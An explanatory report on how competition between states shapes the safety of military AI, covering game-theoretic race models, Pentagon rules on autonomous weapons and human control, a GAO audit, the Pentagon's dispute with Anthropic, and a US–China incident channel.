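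Armies don't necessarily abandon a technology when it fails. The US Army kept using Patriot after the system's failures in 2003 because it highly valued a defence against missiles. Stafford and colleagues cite a far larger example from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. More than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military moved quickly from biplanes to jets. The country taking the risk bore almost all of those losses, and accepted them in order to win.

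In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig argued that technological superiority does not by itself make a country secure, because militaries will lose control of some of what they create. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre denied that military spending on AI amounted to an arms race, but warned that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

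### When a lagging state takes the risk

Stafford and colleagues' model, used earlier to illustrate risk compensation, also explains which state is likely to deploy first. Each state can wait, use its most capable version of the technology, or use a less capable version that it understands better. A state's knowledge has three levels, with a fixed chance of rising one level in each period.

When a state deploys, it may win, its rival may win, it may cause a disaster that hits both sides, or the race may continue without a decisive result. The severity of the tradeoff between safety and performance depends on how much more dangerous the most capable version is than the better-understood one. Waiting makes both sides safer if neither deploys in the meantime, because the danger disappears at the third level of knowledge.

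A simplified calculation shows when a laggard will refuse to wait. Suppose a state that is behind expects to lose unless it acts. Each time it uses its crude system, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise it can try again. If it keeps trying, and the leader does nothing in the meantime, the race ends in disaster with probability

d/(w + d).

The laggard therefore gambles if its enmity e is greater than the probability that the gamble ends in disaster. With w and d both at 10%, that probability is 50%, so the laggard gambles only if e is above 0.5.

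The full model has a condition of the same form. It multiplies enmity by the chance that a less capable system ends the race in one way or the other. If the leader's lead is one level of knowledge, there are three regions:

- If the product is no more than twice the risk of the better-understood version, neither state deploys anything until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.
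- If the product is higher but still below a second threshold, the laggard waits. The risk rises if it catches up, because both states then start to deploy.
- Above the second threshold, the laggard deploys while it is still behind. The risk now falls if it catches up, because it can get the same performance from a system it understands better.

The factor of two in the first region arises because the two states are tied. Each expects to win half the time if it waits, so its expected loss from waiting is only half the loss from certain defeat. In one of the paper's examples, the better-understood version carries a 1% risk of disaster and the riskier one 11%. If a less capable system ends the race in 14% of attempts, neither state deploys early as long as enmity is below about 0.14. Under the simplified rule for the laggard, the laggard switches at an enmity of about 0.8.

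Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for cases in which the better-understood version is safe enough, the risk of the other is moderate, and knowledge advances either slowly enough or quickly enough. Their numerical tests suggest that it holds more widely, and it also holds with more than two states. A policy that holds a rival back, such as the US limits on exports of advanced chips to China, could therefore make the race safer if the rival gave up, or more dangerous if the rival fell behind but could still gamble.

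The results also hold when a disaster mainly harms the state that causes it. This version of the model is the closest to the military case for safety, since an army suffers from its own unreliable weapons. States no longer have to deploy to stop a rival from causing a disaster first, and an army's fear of its own accidents reduces the danger. But the wish to win still leads states to take more risk than they would without competition.

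### What better reliability would change

The simplified rule also covers the case where reliability gives a military advantage but other shared dangers remain. Suppose 6 of the 10 percentage points of disaster risk come from malfunctions, and 4 come from theft or rash reactions by other states.

| Laggard's system | Chance of winning per use | Risk of disaster per use | Deploys if enmity is above |
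| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Never malfunctions, but wins no more often | 10% | 4% | 0.29 |
| Never malfunctions and wins more often | 30% | 4% | 0.12 |

At an enmity of 0.6, the laggard uses even the crude system, so making the system reliable lowers the probability of disaster from 50% to 12%. At an enmity of 0.3, the laggard would not use the crude system, but it deploys the reliable one and accepts the same 12% risk. Military demand for reliability thus makes a very hostile race safer, but it may make a race more dangerous if the laggard had held back because the weapons did not work well enough.

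Partial advances in safety may be making governments more willing to field autonomous weapons that still carry substantial risks. Stafford and colleagues warned of this in 2022, writing that major powers had held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes.

Reliability could also make small leads more decisive, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that this usually makes races more dangerous. In the earlier illustration of two evenly matched racers, an exponent r can represent this effect. Each racer's chance of winning is its performance raised to the power r, divided by the sum of both racers' performances raised to that power. A higher r makes a lead more decisive.

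| Power r | Chance of winning with a 10% lead | Risk of disaster at the equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 51% | 20% |
| 1 | 52% | 33% |
| 2 | 55% | 50% |
| 4 | 59% | 67% |

When weapons often fail at random, the weaker side sometimes wins by luck. Reliable weapons reduce the role of luck, which would correspond to a higher r. If r rose from 1 to 2, the risk would rise from 33% to 50%, no matter how much safer each point of performance had become. The size of this effect in a real conflict is unknown, but its direction is the opposite of what the military case for safety implies.

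### When ruin would be shared

The last of the three models, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is the least hopeful. In the model, the first state to deploy AGI gains an enormous prize, the second gains almost nothing, and a catastrophe would ruin both equally. The danger depends on the speed of deployment, so both states would be safer if they waited for safety research. They deploy early anyway, in what the paper calls the "suicide region", where the expected result is negative even for the state that deploys.

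The explanation is that the catastrophe cancels out of the decision. Suppose a working system is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first, and that each state expects to lose 80 from the risk of catastrophe whichever of them deploys. If the system works 60% of the time, the payoffs are as follows:

| What happens | System works 60% of the time | System works 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
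| The state deploys first | −20 | +10 |
| Its rival deploys first | −80 | −80 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

A state that is sure its rival will deploy gets −20 by going first and −80 otherwise, so it goes first. If the expected loss from catastrophe rose from 80 to 800, both figures would fall by 720 and the difference would still be 60. Better reliability raises the difference to 90. The paper also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter states, because they leave the prize as attractive as before.

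The cancellation depends on the belief that the rival will deploy anyway. The paper contrasts its result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which states choose before the race begins and can both hold back if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. In the table, a state that trusts its rival to wait gets −20 from deploying and 0 from waiting, so it also waits. But greater reliability can undermine this restraint. Once the system works 90% of the time, deploying alone is worth +10, and a state would break an agreement to wait even if it trusted its rival completely.

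How bad it is to come second also matters. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and they argue that cooperation would serve states better than racing. If second place were worth 70, a state whose system worked 60% of the time would get −10 by letting its rival go first and −20 by going first itself, so it would prefer to come second. If its system worked 90% of the time, it would prefer to go first.

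*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes to eliminate the region by sharing the prize or by making whoever deploys liable for the harm to both sides. Sharing seems more practical between states, since no court could realistically collect damages on that scale from a nuclear power.

None of the three models supports the idea that military demand for reliability is enough. In the first, reliability helps when states are already taking the greatest risks they can. In the other two, reliability can increase the pressure to deploy unless it also reduces the shared danger or the states can trust each other to wait.

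### What the Pentagon asks for

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is about control, which serves commanders as well as bystanders. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, leaving its core unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Its purpose is to prevent unintended engagements, meaning attacks that nobody ordered (Edwards, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*). According to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive requires testing, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon begins to behave in unintended ways.

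But the directive has gaps. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version does not require senior officials to review some weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, as long as those weapons target equipment and not people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. A mistake in such software could affect many weapons at once.

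The June memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so it is unclear whether the update will tighten or loosen the requirements for testing and human intervention.

Other policies put more weight on speed. In January 2026, the Pentagon said it would become an "AI-first" force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and by early December its planners had an internal memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate bill would set up a similar command, but neither chamber's defence bill had become law by mid-November (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Defense Readout*).

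Hegseth's September memo on defences against drones shows how the Pentagon weighs speed against safety. Commanders must consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This limit speeds up approval without making anything less safe, since a second identical review adds little. But according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo also allows interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk, so operators can use a system before officials have completed its documentation.

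A GAO report of October 2026 gives a rare view of what happens inside AI projects. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 under way, including systems that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations.
- Four reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
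- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.
- The division that helps teach the principles had filled three of its 10 authorised positions, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, which are non-binding guidance. Still, monitoring is half of the government's definition of controllability. If armies automatically paid for whatever made their weapons controllable, every official would presumably know who would monitor the system.

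### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a commander's control over an AI model is distinct from limits that protect other people. Early in 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring companies that sell it AI models to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with actions against the company that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented and coercive.

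The June memorandum made the conflict more general. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

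The rule makes military sense because a weapon that its manufacturer can switch off in the middle of a war is unreliable, whatever the manufacturer's motives. But it also removes a check on uses that the government permits and outsiders consider dangerous. A developer that keeps this check risks losing a very large customer. For Anthropic, limits on use had a positive τ in this market, even if better obedience would have had a negative one.

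### Rivals and the incident channel

The Chinese leadership also has an interest in controllable weapons, because China's army answers to the Communist Party, which would not want systems that act without orders. Chinese military authors write about keeping AI controllable too. Their writing shows that they recognise the problem, but it is weaker evidence of what China would field in a crisis, just as the Pentagon's principles are a poor guide to what its project teams do.

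The White House memorandum, by contrast, claims that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. It offers no evidence, but the belief could matter even if it is wrong. In the main version of Stafford and colleagues' model, a leader sometimes deploys a riskier system to end the race before a reckless laggard can cause a disaster. So if each side believes the other is reckless, both may take more risks.

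The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. If an autonomous system fired by mistake, its owner could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Both sides would benefit, and neither would have to slow its AI development. The channel would help much less if the weapon had worked as its commander intended.
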